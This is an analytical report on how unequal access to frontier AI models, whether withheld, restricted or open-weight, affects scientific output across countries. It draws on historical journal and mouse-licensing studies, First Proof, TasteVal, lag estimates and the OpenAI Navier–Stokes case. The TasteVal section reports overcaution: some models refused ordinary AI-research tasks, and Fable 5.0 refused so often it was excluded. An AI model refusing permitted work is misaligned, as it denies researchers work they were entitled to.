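A library that goes from almost no journals to thousands is like a laboratory that goes from no AI to a good model. Few scientists with an internet connection are in that position today, since even those who cannot use Mythos can use another model. The gains of 30% to 40% are therefore better evidence of what scientists lose by having no AI than of what they lose by having last year's models. Neither study followed universities that later lost the journals, so neither can show whether the gains would have lasted.

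### Easier access to engineered mice

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two technologies for engineering laboratory mice. Cre-lox lets biologists delete a gene only in chosen tissues, and OncoMouse technology produces mice prone to cancer. DuPont strictly limited academic use and claimed rights over discoveries researchers made with the mice.

In the late 1990s DuPont relaxed these terms in two agreements with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research. The Cre-lox agreement, which NIH published, allowed free use in noncommercial biomedical research but excluded, for example, work on crops. Russo reported in *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements* that a nonprofit breeder, the Jackson Laboratory, could now supply the mice to both universities and companies. More than a year later, NIH announced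 the second agreement, on the cancer-prone mice, in *OncoMouse® Agreement*.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) used the agreements as a natural experiment. It tracked citations to more than 2,000 journal articles that had each introduced a type of mouse. About a tenth of the articles described mice covered by the agreements, and the rest described mice whose terms of access had not changed.

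After the agreements, citations to the covered mice rose relative to the others, and most of the additional citations came from researchers or institutions that had never cited that mouse. The citing articles also appeared in a wider range of journals and had many more keywords not previously linked to the mouse, as might happen when an immunologist uses a mouse bred for cancer research. These measures are imperfect, since an author can cite a mouse without using it, and someone citing a mouse for the first time may already have worked in the field for years.

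The kind of research that grew depended on what the old terms had restricted. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get, and their extra citations came in basic research journals. Cancer-prone mice had been available, but scientists needed separate licences as their work moved towards applications, and the extra citations came in applied journals. Limits on AI models could distort research in the same way, since Fable's block on biology queries would hold back drug discovery but not astronomy.

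Opening access did not reduce the supply of new engineered mice, according to the published version of the study by Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016). AI developers might respond differently because they have to pay for very expensive models out of sales. Most engineered mice came from academic laboratories, which have other reasons to create them.

Research mice are a closer comparison to AI models than journals are, because reading about a mouse is no substitute for having one. The comparison is closest for models with downloadable weights, since a laboratory with a breeding pair can raise its own supply. But a mouse is useful only for a narrow set of experiments, cannot do any of the research itself, and is not replaced by a better version every few months. The mouse study also examined access within science generally and did not compare countries, so it provides little evidence on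 whether one nation would fall behind another.

### How far the comparison holds

Anyone who has read a journal article can pass on what it says. A Swiss colleague's letter summarising a German paper would have given an American chemist in 1917 much of what mattered. A summary can't replace access to a frontier model, because researchers use it to do work. Tomás in Recife can read a proof that somebody found with Mythos, but he can't use Mythos on his own problem.

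The chemist was worse off than Tomás in another way, though, having lost access to the other side's discoveries, while Tomás loses only a tool for making discoveries. He can still build on the results of scientists with better models, as long as they publish. The wartime losses may therefore overstate the harm to a country that lost a model but kept its journals and foreign colleagues.

Iaria and colleagues also found that losing access to the top 1% of papers, judged by citations to date, did about twice as much harm as losing access to the top 3%. This wartime result applies to AI models only for tasks that the withheld model can do and the available ones can't. Papers contain different discoveries, so the second-best paper can't replace the best, but two models can do mostly the same things. Fable's users, for example, kept working with Opus during the June suspension without an obvious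 loss.

The historical studies and the AI studies also differ on who is most affected. In the war, scientists with above-median output lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the rest, although the less productive ones lost more relative to their earlier output. Productive institutions also gained most from OARE. But AI comments on preprints mainly helped early-career authors and those outside the English-speaking world. This may be because scientists need expertise to use a difficult paper, whereas a model can supply some of that expertise. If so, weaker universities have more to lose from an AI ban than the history of journal access suggests.

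The war does resemble a ban based on nationality in one respect, because access depended on which side a scientist's country was on. Scientists in neutral countries did not cite less foreign research during the war or the boycott. But controls like those of June 2026 covered every foreign country, so under them a neutral country would have to rely on Chinese models or open weights.

Timing is harder to compare. German journals reached Harvard about 100 days late in the early 1920s, close to the four months by which open models trail closed ones. But the boycott also kept people from meeting, and a four-month delay probably matters more when the tools improve as fast as AI models do. The isolation lasted about twelve years, compared with 18 days for the controls on Fable, so the wartime evidence is relevant mainly to long exclusions.

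Only the war study has evidence on recovery, and its explanation is uncertain. Scientists returning to German research in 1926 had years of unread papers to catch up on, and many had lost touch with the people who wrote them. Someone who regains access to a frontier model has no such backlog and can use the newest version the same day. The loss should therefore fade faster than it did after the war, except where others have already solved the problems that person was working on.

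## How much stronger the withheld models are

An access gap reduces a country's research output only if the withheld model can do work that the available models can't, or can do the same work much faster. Mathematicians were among the first to test this. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for about a week so that no model could find them online.

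### The first round of First Proof

In February 2026 the organisers tried the ten questions on ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, the best models then open to the public. These models solved two. Outside teams solved one more. Google and OpenAI, using their own research systems, produced at least partial solutions to eight.

If better models explain the difference, the gap was large, but it depended on employer rather than country. The totals use different standards, because the eight include partial solutions. The companies may also have had other advantages, since they could afford to run a model many times and keep its best attempt, and they employ mathematicians who could have steered it.

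Outsiders could not separate these explanations. The organisers did not run the companies' systems and, as Nature reported, could not independently check that the systems had worked without human help. According to Harvard University, they also found some submitted solutions nearly impossible to vet. The introduction to *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a guest post by Kolda, one of the organisers, quotes a report that several submissions seemed to come from weeklong dialogues that mathematicians had checked. The rules forbade such help. The quotation does not identify the teams, so it casts doubt on the round in general but is not evidence against Google or OpenAI in particular.

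### The later round, with public models only

Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the organisers demanded access and transparency from any company taking part in the next round. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten new problems with human proofs of up to eight pages, compared with five pages in February. They accepted only systems built on models that were publicly available by 28 May. They ran every system themselves for up to 24 hours without human input, and 30 experts refereed the anonymous solutions much as they would journal papers.

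OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and three academic teams entered harnesses, which are programs that call public models and manage their work on a problem. On seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The best single system got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

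The rules excluded human help and unreleased models, so the round gives some idea of what extra computing can do. In April the problem-setters tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 on the problems with a 30-minute limit, and none of the models solved any. This was partly because the organisers had dropped two candidate problems after models found an easy route through the existing literature. About a month later, systems built on the same generation of models solved seven with more time and money. Part of the improvement came from GPT-5.5 Pro, which the problem-setters had been unable to test privately in April.

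More computing helps, though not reliably. Running ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by itself on all ten problems cost $117, while running the harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which used the same model, cost $4,799. On a problem in probability, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University produced a solution that referees judged correct and new, at a cost of $712. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed on that problem at a cost of $16, and the UCLA harness failed at a cost of $637.

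A gap in computing power is easier to close than a gap in access to models. A university in Recife could have paid for any of these runs from an ordinary research grant, but it could not have bought access with any grant to the systems that Google and OpenAI used in February.

The later round excluded unreleased models, so it could not measure how much those systems added, but it does allow a rough guess at how long their advantage lasted. Public systems solved two problems in February and seven by early June, close to the companies' February total. If the two sets were equally hard, public systems caught up in less than four months. However, the later problems allowed longer proofs, and the later systems used much more computing than a single query. OpenAI's later mathematical results are more direct evidence of what unreleased models can do.

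### Choosing experiments: TasteVal

Most scientists spend more time deciding what to try next than proving stated results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how well 20 AI models and human experts make such decisions, using eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts.

The model under test described an experiment in words but never wrote code. A separate coding agent, always Opus 4.8, ran the experiment and reported the results, and the model then chose the next one. A run ended after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a widely used AI chip, or after 120 hours in all. The 24 experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, had the same coding agent and limits but were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best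 expert attempt on each task as their baseline.

Models were scored mainly by how much computing time they saved. If a human expert needs 40 chip-hours to reach a certain result and the model needs 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Opus 5.5 did best, with an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, whose cost was mostly salary.

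The table compares some of the closed models with two open-weight ones. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives the release months of the open models.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Weights | Compute multiplier | Final score (best expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | September | Closed | 2.30 | 1.14 |
| Opus 5.0, maximum effort | July | Closed | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Opus 4.8 | May | Closed | 0.84 | 1.01 |
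| GLM 5.3 | August | Open | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Opus 5.0, low effort | July | Closed | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Opus 4.7 | April | Closed | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Kimi K3 | July | Open | 0.45 | 0.89 |

Opus 5.5 was about 3.9 times as efficient as the open model GLM 5.3, but its final score was only 28% higher. A laboratory with the open model would usually reach a fairly similar result but would need far more computing time, which would matter mainly in a race to be first.

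Since December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before that. But final scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of speeding up. On these trends, a model four months newer would be about 2.5 times as efficient and would score about 21% higher.

Extra computing can make up for some of this gap. Jaffe and Sherburn forced Opus 5.0 to keep thinking between experiments instead of waiting for results. This cost 53% more and made the model an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, worth about 1.4 months of progress, although the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain. But at its lowest effort setting, Opus 5.0 was no more efficient than GLM 5.3, which is free to download. A researcher who can only afford to run a leading model at low effort may therefore do just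 as well with a free one.

The individual scores are uncertain because results varied greatly from task to task. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any one model's score. The tasks were also unusually suited to AI because each gave quick, clear feedback and needed only one chip, which is true of little research in biology or physics.

### How far open models trail released ones

The usual estimate is that open-weight models are four months behind the leading closed models, but it depends on a fairly generous test. Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into one score and re-estimated that score repeatedly from resampled data. It treated an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model then available and found the most recent date whose leading closed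 model it had caught up with. If the open model had to have the higher score outright, the lag would be six months.

Other methods give similar answers for general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, based on how long a person would take to do the tasks that the models can complete. The longest task that closed models can manage doubles in length about every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days since a closed model first reached an open model's score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

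Open models lag further behind on tests that developers cannot see. *How far behind are open models?* compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones and found lags of 4 to 6 months on the public set and 8 to 10 months on the private set. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to public tests. New research resembles a private test more than a public one, so four months may understate the lag for scientists working on unfamiliar problems.

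Open models also lag behind closed ones on particular skills. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM 5.3 was the best open model for cybersecurity and matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that used photographs of furniture assembly.

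Open models did about as well on TasteVal as the general estimates would predict. Closed models passed the efficiency of GLM 5.3, the best open model tested, with Opus 4.8 in late May. GLM 5.3 was therefore about four months behind when Opus 5.5 arrived in September.

### How far released models trail internal ones

No comparable estimate seems to exist of how far released models lag behind internal ones, because outsiders cannot test unreleased models. Epoch AI acknowledges that leading developers do not always release their best models and that its estimates exclude the unreleased ones. For example, it includes Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician in its data but marks it as unreleased and gives it no overall score.

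Release dates give some minimum figures for how far public access lags. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 over ten business days before Anthropic released it, so a working version existed at least two weeks before customers could use it. Selected users had access to GPT-5.6 Sol 13 days before the public did, and to Mythos about two months before the release of its public counterpart, Fable 5.

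These are lower limits, because a developer's staff can start using a model before any outsider does. For Mythos, two months is a reasonable estimate of the delay between access for selected users and access for the public. The gap between staff and the public is probably longer, and for a model that is never sold, it lasts until someone releases an equally good one.

### The worked example with measured lags

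The earlier example set m, the speed-up from AI, at 5 in one country and 3 in the other. If m doubles every year, that difference is a lag of about nine months. Most of the measured lags are shorter, so the better-equipped country's lead would be smaller than in the example.

| What the slower country uses | Lag | Its m | Lead if AI speeds up 30% of the work | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
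| Released models, while the other has restricted ones | 2 months | 4.5 | 1% | 3% | 8% |
| Open models, while the other has released ones | 4 months | 4.0 | 2% | 6% | 17% |
| Open models, while the other has restricted ones | 6 months | 3.5 | 3% | 10% | 27% |
| Open models, judged by private benchmarks | 9 months | 3.0 | 5% | 15% | 43% |

A country whose scientists can buy accounts but cannot get restricted models is only slightly behind, unless AI does nearly all the research work. A country cut off from all closed models is considerably further behind, so sanctions or a company's rules on which countries it serves can do more harm than a staged release.

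The yearly doubling was also an assumption, and it matters as much as the lag. If m doubled every three months, as the compute multiplier on TasteVal has recently done, a four-month lag would leave the slower country with m = 2.0, and the leads would be 12%, 35% and 98%. That rate comes from AI research with fast feedback, so it applies more to a developer's engineers than to botanists.

### Why a benchmark gap may not become a research gap

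TasteVal and First Proof tested models working without scientists. Measuring the loss from an access gap would require a trial that randomly assigns scientists to the newest model, an older one or none, and then compares their research. No such trial seems to have been published. The experiment with AI comments on preprints compared some AI help with no help, rather than stronger models with weaker ones. Merali's experiment compared successive models, but on tasks other than scientific research.

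The suspension of Fable 5 suggested that a better model helps mainly when people give it harder work. According to Mozilla's figures, both open and closed models can handle tasks that would take a person less than about eight hours, so the harder work is probably tasks that would take longer than that.

Scientists also have to decide which questions deserve an answer, and the newest models are still weak at that. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that these models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. When Anthropic asked models to judge pairs of AI safety research proposals, Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. If choosing the question remains a human job,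 a country with good scientists keeps an advantage that does not depend on access to the models.

TasteVal does not test how well models choose research questions, because every task supplied the question. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality, and none contained a structural component new to the literature. The human experts did not produce any either, so the test probably left little room for that kind of idea.

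Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks to test whether the difference between models shrinks without a clear score, which real research rarely provides. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both fell by roughly half, so the newer model kept its relative lead. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, but the result gives no reason to think that old and new models perform equally well on messy problems.

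Checking a better model's work takes up some of the time the model saves. The First Proof referees found that AI systems often worked through the routine steps in detail and then passed quickly over the hardest one, or cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. It took 30 specialists to judge 39 solutions. A mathematics department that received hundreds of such proofs from a stronger model would soon run short of people to check them, unless a computer could do it.

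Users also can't access all of a released model's ability, because it refuses some tasks. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight TasteVal tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn left Fable 5.0 out of the comparison because it refused so often, even though the work was ordinary AI research.

These are all reasons to expect a smaller effect on research than the scores suggest, but averages can also hide the cases where access matters most. No public system made progress on the metric geometry problem, however much its designers spent. If an internal model could solve it, a multiplier of 2 or 4 would not describe the difference, because researchers using public models would have no proof at all.

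## Publication records, usage data and surveys across countries

Publication records cover millions of papers, so they can show whether scientists with more powerful AI publish better research than others. But it is much harder to tell whether the AI is the reason, because scientists with the best AI usually also have more money, better instruments and better-known colleagues.

### AI, supercomputers and new ideas

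For *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025), Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov collected more than five million AI papers, published between 2000 and 2024 in 27 fields, by searching titles, abstracts and keywords for 203 terms. They also searched acknowledgements for supercomputer use, since scientists usually thank the centre that ran their calculations there. About 228,000 papers mentioned such use, and 25,160 of those were also AI papers.

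They then took papers published since 2017 that were among the 1% most cited in their field and year, and checked which had introduced a new word that later papers adopted. About 5% of papers that used neither AI nor a supercomputer had introduced such a word. The figure was 7% to 8% for papers that used one of the two and 16% for papers that used both, compared with about 10% if the separate gains had added up. These percentages are predictions from a statistical model that adjusts for factors including the journal's standing, the authors' earlier citations and whether their university ranks in the world's top 100.

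The extra gain from combining AI with a supercomputer was clearest in the United States and weaker in the European Union. In China the estimate was less than a third of the American one, and the true gain could easily have been zero. In the rest of the world the estimate was large but far too imprecise to rely on. Using AI without a supercomputer was associated with more new words in all four regions. That estimate was highest in the rest of the world, which is mildly encouraging for countries with little hardware.

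The study covers much more than frontier models. Its 203 terms include "neural network" and "machine learning", but also "virtual reality" and "unmanned aerial vehicle", so a 2005 paper about drones could count as AI. Bianchini and colleagues got similar but less certain results with a short list of core terms. But most of these papers used software that the scientists could write themselves or download without a developer's approval.

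### Why AI research became more concentrated

To measure inequality between countries, Bianchini and colleagues used the mean log deviation:

MLD = (1/N) × Σ ln(μ / yᵢ)

Here N is the number of countries, yᵢ is the number of papers from country i, and μ is the average number per country. If two countries publish 50 papers each, the MLD is 0. If one publishes 90 and the other 10, it is 0.51. If both then double their output, it stays at 0.51. A rising MLD therefore means that weaker countries' output is growing more slowly, in percentage terms, than the leaders', not necessarily that it is falling.

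By this measure, inequality between countries in AI papers rose sharply in the decade to 2024, while inequality in research as a whole stayed about the same or fell slightly. Something specific to AI was evidently concentrating the work in fewer countries.

Restricted access to frontier models is unlikely to have been the main cause. The rise began around 2014, eight years before ChatGPT. China and the United States contributed most to the growth in papers, even though OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. The EU's 27 members together also publish a lot of research combining AI with supercomputing, although they build few notable models. Money, hardware and trained people explain this pattern better.

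Hardware is very unevenly spread. In 2023 four countries had 74% of the capacity on the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, and only 56 countries appear in Bianchini and colleagues' data on these machines. They also found that countries with more supercomputing capacity produced more breakthrough papers, but they compared national totals, and big countries tend to have more of both.

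### Do larger models lead to better papers?

Castellacci and colleagues argue that unequal access to AI has already begun to produce unequal results, because researchers who use larger models publish in higher-impact journals. They base this on *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which describes its evidence only as "suggestive".

Trišović and colleagues found 522,248 papers that cited at least one of 1,629 foundation models, which are large pretrained models that people can reuse for many tasks. They used a language model to classify each citation, based on the surrounding sentences, by whether the scientists had only mentioned the foundation model, used it unchanged, or trained it further for their own purposes. They checked samples by hand and corrected for false positives. In 2024, about 1.1% of all scientific papers used a foundation model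 unchanged and 0.3% customised one.

Since 2020, papers using a model with ten times as many parameters (the values adjusted during training) have appeared in journals with an impact factor 0.9 higher on average, and have received 1.2 times as many citations. A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of citations its recent articles receive in a year. Both results are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the analysis accounted for only about 9% of the variation in impact factor and 14% of the variation in citations.

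Trišović and colleagues adjusted for year and field but not for institution. Suppose rich laboratories publish in journals with an average impact factor of 8 and poor ones in journals averaging 5, whatever model they use, and that 60% of papers from rich laboratories use a large model but only 20% of those from poor ones. With equal numbers of papers from each group, the large-model papers would have an average impact factor of 7.25 and the small-model papers 6.0. Large models would appear to add 1.25 points despite having no effect.

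Money and reputation probably explain part of the result. A laboratory that can afford to run a large model can also afford more experiments, and its name may help it with editors and readers. Reputation had that effect in the publication races that Hill and Stein studied. A better test would follow the same scientists before and after they moved to a larger model, much as Bao and colleagues compared papers by the same senior author with and without signs of ChatGPT use.

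Size is also a crude measure of a model's usefulness. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and led to a Nobel Prize, is far smaller than a modern chatbot, yet biologists and chemists adopt it more than any other model.

### Most scientists were not using frontier models

The models in these papers were on average 3.3 years old in linguistics and chemistry and 6.0 years old in physics. One of the most popular was ResNet-152, an image classifier from 2015. A four-month delay in getting a new model would hardly affect a physicist who still relies on ResNet-152.

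Lack of permission was seldom the obstacle either, because 78% of the models scientists had adopted since 2019 were open. Nearly three-quarters of the models they used in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters, although most of the models developers were building were larger. In 2015 the models scientists used were on average 5.4 times the size of those being built, but by 2024 new models were 6.9 times the size of those in use. Trišović and colleagues think the cost and difficulty of running large models are a plausible reason for this change.

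The review by Castellacci and colleagues gives a much larger gap of 26 times, but this figure compares medians instead of means and probably comes from an earlier version of the study. The review also reports that use of closed models grew 336% a year, against 20% for open ones. In the current version of the study, the figures are 423% and 24% for 2020 to 2023. Both sets of figures show use of closed models growing much faster. This matters more for the future than their low level of use in 2024, because scientists were starting to depend on models that a developer or government can withhold.

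The study probably understates how much AI models already contributed to research. It detects a model only if a paper cites it, so it misses a chemist who uses Claude to debug code but doesn't cite it. The data also end in 2024, before agentic systems could carry out much research.

### What country usage figures leave out

The best-known international figures on AI use, including Microsoft's country ranking, cover whole populations without separating out scientists, so they are a poor guide to AI use in research.

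Fewer than 12% of people in sub-Saharan Africa have access to AI, according to Global Voices' *Sub-Saharan Africa* (2026). An expert interviewed in the article considers electricity the main obstacle, because a user needs a charged device and a stable connection before the price of a subscription matters.

Usage data from American developers have a more serious gap because they leave out blocked countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, where the developers have no lawful customers. A scientist in Shanghai who gets around the block through a server in Singapore will probably be counted as a Singaporean user, so the data understate use in China and overstate it in Singapore. Developers also cannot see how people use models downloaded to their own machines, and people in blocked countries have the most reason to use such models.

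Studies of scientific writing show more clearly who uses AI in research. Castellacci and colleagues cite two such studies. Kusumegi and colleagues analysed 2.1 million preprints and found that scientists who adopted language models produced 23.7% to 89.3% more papers, depending on their field and background. The gains were largest in the social sciences and humanities and among people whose first language was not English. Khan and colleagues examined more than 230,000 articles and found that authors in poorer regions took up AI writing tools faster than Western authors, who still received more citations. Scientists in poorer regions evidently had a model good enough for writing, but better English did little to make their work more visible.

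### Surveys of researchers

The most widely quoted figure about African researchers is that only 5% have the computing power they need for AI. It comes from *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024), a guest post on the United Nations Development Programme's website. Tsado and Lee analysed the computing use of 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, an online network that Lee co-founded, rather than asking researchers what they needed. About 1% had AI chips at their workplace and could use them as much as they liked. Another 4% paid to use chips over the internet, and most of them could afford only about $1,000 a month. The remaining 95% used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, which offers limited free computing.

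A Brookings essay from February 2025 still describes the sample behind the figure correctly, but *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) applies the figure to African AI researchers in general.

| | Tsado and Lee | Channing and Ghosh |
|---|---|---|
| Who the 5% belong to | 11,000 data scientists on Zindi | Africa's AI research community |
| What the other 95% use | Laptops without AI chips, or Google Colab | Limited free tools |
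| Time between changes to a model in training | 30 minutes for start-ups and innovators in rich countries, up to six days for African ones | 30 minutes in rich countries, six days for African researchers |

Tsado and Lee do not explain how they arrived at the comparison between 30 minutes and six days. Their prices are also rough. In one place $1,000 a month pays for two hours a day on an A100, an older AI chip, and in another $5,000 pays for five hours, which works out at about $17 and $33 an hour. They were also arguing that donors should buy chips for Africa, something Tsado's organisation had worked on. These problems don't disprove the shortage, but the 5% figure is an estimate for one network, not for all African scientists.

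More importantly for model access, the figure covers the chips people need to train AI or run it themselves, not the use of frontier models through an account.

Academics in rich countries also complain about their computing resources. Channing and Ghosh cite a survey in which 66% of scientists rated their satisfaction with these resources at three out of five or lower, and only 10% had state-of-the-art hardware. The 66% includes scientists who chose three, the middle of the scale, and so were neither satisfied nor dissatisfied.

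The Science for Africa Foundation (2026) surveyed institutions between March and April 2026, receiving 118 submissions from 28 countries and keeping 67 after checking their quality. The institutions' average readiness for scientific computing was 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 3. The foundation concluded that the problem was "not hardware scarcity alone" but a weakness of the whole system around the hardware. Institutions with no computing staff may have been the least likely to submit a usable form, in which case the true average would be lower.

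Upstream's April 2026 article *doing science in the age of ai* describes a smaller survey of 212 people from the community around Bioinformatics Outreach Nigeria, a group that builds skills in computational biology and open science. The article argues that AI can help scientists in poorer countries get around old barriers, but may reinforce them without investment in access and infrastructure. People who join such a group are probably more skilled with computers than most Nigerian biologists, so their answers may not be typical.

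In December 2025, more than 20 physicists from several continents discussed AI at a research institute in Santa Barbara, California. According to Hashimoto's summary, *AI and the Research–Education Environment of Physics* (2025), they saw researchers worldwide as divided between those who can use frontier models and those who cannot, and they compared this to the arrival of personal computers. The participants came from major institutions, so this is mostly the view of people with access, and nobody counted the researchers without it.

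### Telling a lack of access from other shortages

These data are reasonable evidence that money and hardware limit AI research in poorer countries. They contain almost nothing about scientists who could have paid for a model but were refused it. The closest example is one interview in the Brookings essay, in which Sienka Dounia, an African AI safety researcher, said he met scepticism when he asked developers for access.

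Price and permission are separate barriers to using frontier models. Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues (2026) write in *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information and its Impact* that paid interfaces put the key abilities of frontier language models beyond the reach of many poor institutions. A grant would solve that problem, but it would not help a Chinese university that Anthropic refuses to serve, or anyone still waiting for government approval.

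Hardware shortages also coincide with more basic ones, such as a lack of reliable electricity. According to Brookings, only 51.5% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had electricity in 2022, and the region averaged 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America. A power cut stops both people who use Fable through an account and people who run Kimi K3 on a local machine.

Weather forecasting shows that a model can be available and still work badly. Mozaffari and colleagues cite a finding that temperature forecasts seven days ahead in rich countries are more accurate than forecasts one day ahead in poor ones. A newer AI system from Europe's main forecasting centre improved on the older method overall, but the gains were largest in wealthy and densely populated regions. AI weather models are trained on past records, which are thinner where there are fewer weather stations. A meteorologist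 in Kampala could therefore have the same model as one in Paris and still get worse forecasts. Language models have a similar weakness, because their training text and evaluation tests represent some regions and languages much better than others.

Lack of training and legal uncertainty can limit the use of AI even where access is good, and a better model would not remove either obstacle. Castellacci and colleagues report that women use AI less than men do, and that differences in familiarity with the technology explain about 71% of the gap. They also cite a survey of 6,215 researchers in which 70% named legal uncertainty as the main barrier to adopting AI.

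Comparing China and Nigeria comes closest to separating these causes. Chinese scientists have money, hardware and training but no lawful access to ChatGPT or Claude, and their output of AI papers has grown enormously. Nigerian scientists can open an account with either company, but many lack the money, chips and reliable power to do much with it. Up to 2024, poverty seems to have held back a country's AI research more than being barred from American models did. But China was unusually well placed to cope with being barred, because it has its own developers and its scientists used ChatGPT despite the ban. A country with neither rich universities nor its own developer might suffer much more.

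A survey could separate the causes much better by asking scientists which model they would use for their current project if it were free, whether they have ever applied for access to a model and been refused, and, if so, what they did instead.

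## Reports from mathematics and cryptography

Without such a survey, some of the best evidence about restricted models comes from reports of what happened in particular fields. These are like medical case reports, which can show that a drug sometimes causes a rash but not how often. One theorem can show that a company's unreleased model could do something nobody had managed without it. It can't show how many other problems the model failed to solve, or whether a university with the same model would have succeeded too. Companies also choose which successes to announce.

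According to the speed formula, an access gap should do more harm in mathematics and cryptography, where nearly all the work is thinking, than in experimental fields.

### How an internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years, mathematicians had tried to find out whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth or its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's model proved that the speed can grow without limit when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and the official rules accept a proof of this case as a solution.

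According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began training the model on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. They ran many copies as agents, in groups whose members could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

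Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The researchers then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the start. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

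OpenAI's staff used the model on a famous problem four days after its training began. No outsider could have done so that early, because even a company that releases every model as soon as it is ready must finish training it first. The public has to wait for the rest of the training, then for testing and any staged release.

Most universities could not have afforded to run the model at this scale, even with permission to use it. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens of output on Navier–Stokes and about 300 billion on all the problems together. OpenAI's internal model has no public price, but at the $40 per million tokens that Anthropic charges for Mythos 5.2, the Navier–Stokes run would have cost about $5.2 million. Anthropic's largest research credit, $50,000, would have paid for less than 1% of it.

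Outsiders can judge this result better than the companies' solutions in the February round of First Proof, because OpenAI described what its researchers did and published a proof that anyone can check by computer. But although OpenAI calls the model "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, it does not report giving Astra the same 10,000 agents and hints, so the result may be partly due to the computing power.

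### A rumour, a rival team and an idea from Spain

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced solutions to several closely related problems. He had worked with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and used various AI models, including OpenAI's, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI later realised that the rumour of 1 September had been about Buckmaster and Alpöge.

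Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI took on the proof after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related problem. OpenAI denied wrongdoing and said nobody there had looked up the pair's user data or seen their work before they published it. It acknowledged that they were first to solve one version of the Euler problem, but could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

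Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. A mathematician who does so sends unfinished ideas to a company that may be working on the same problem with a better model. There is no public evidence that OpenAI took anything from Buckmaster, but fear of losing credit could keep researchers from using AI on their best ideas. Researchers in New York face this problem as much as those in Nairobi. They can avoid it by running an open-weight model on their own machines, but those models are usually weaker.

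OpenAI began working on the problem after hearing a rumour that others were making progress, and finished within a week. Mathematicians have usually been able to mention a promising approach at a conference without fearing that a listener would finish the proof within days. If they become more secretive, those who rely on hearing about new ideas early, such as people at small departments far from the main centres, will probably lose most.

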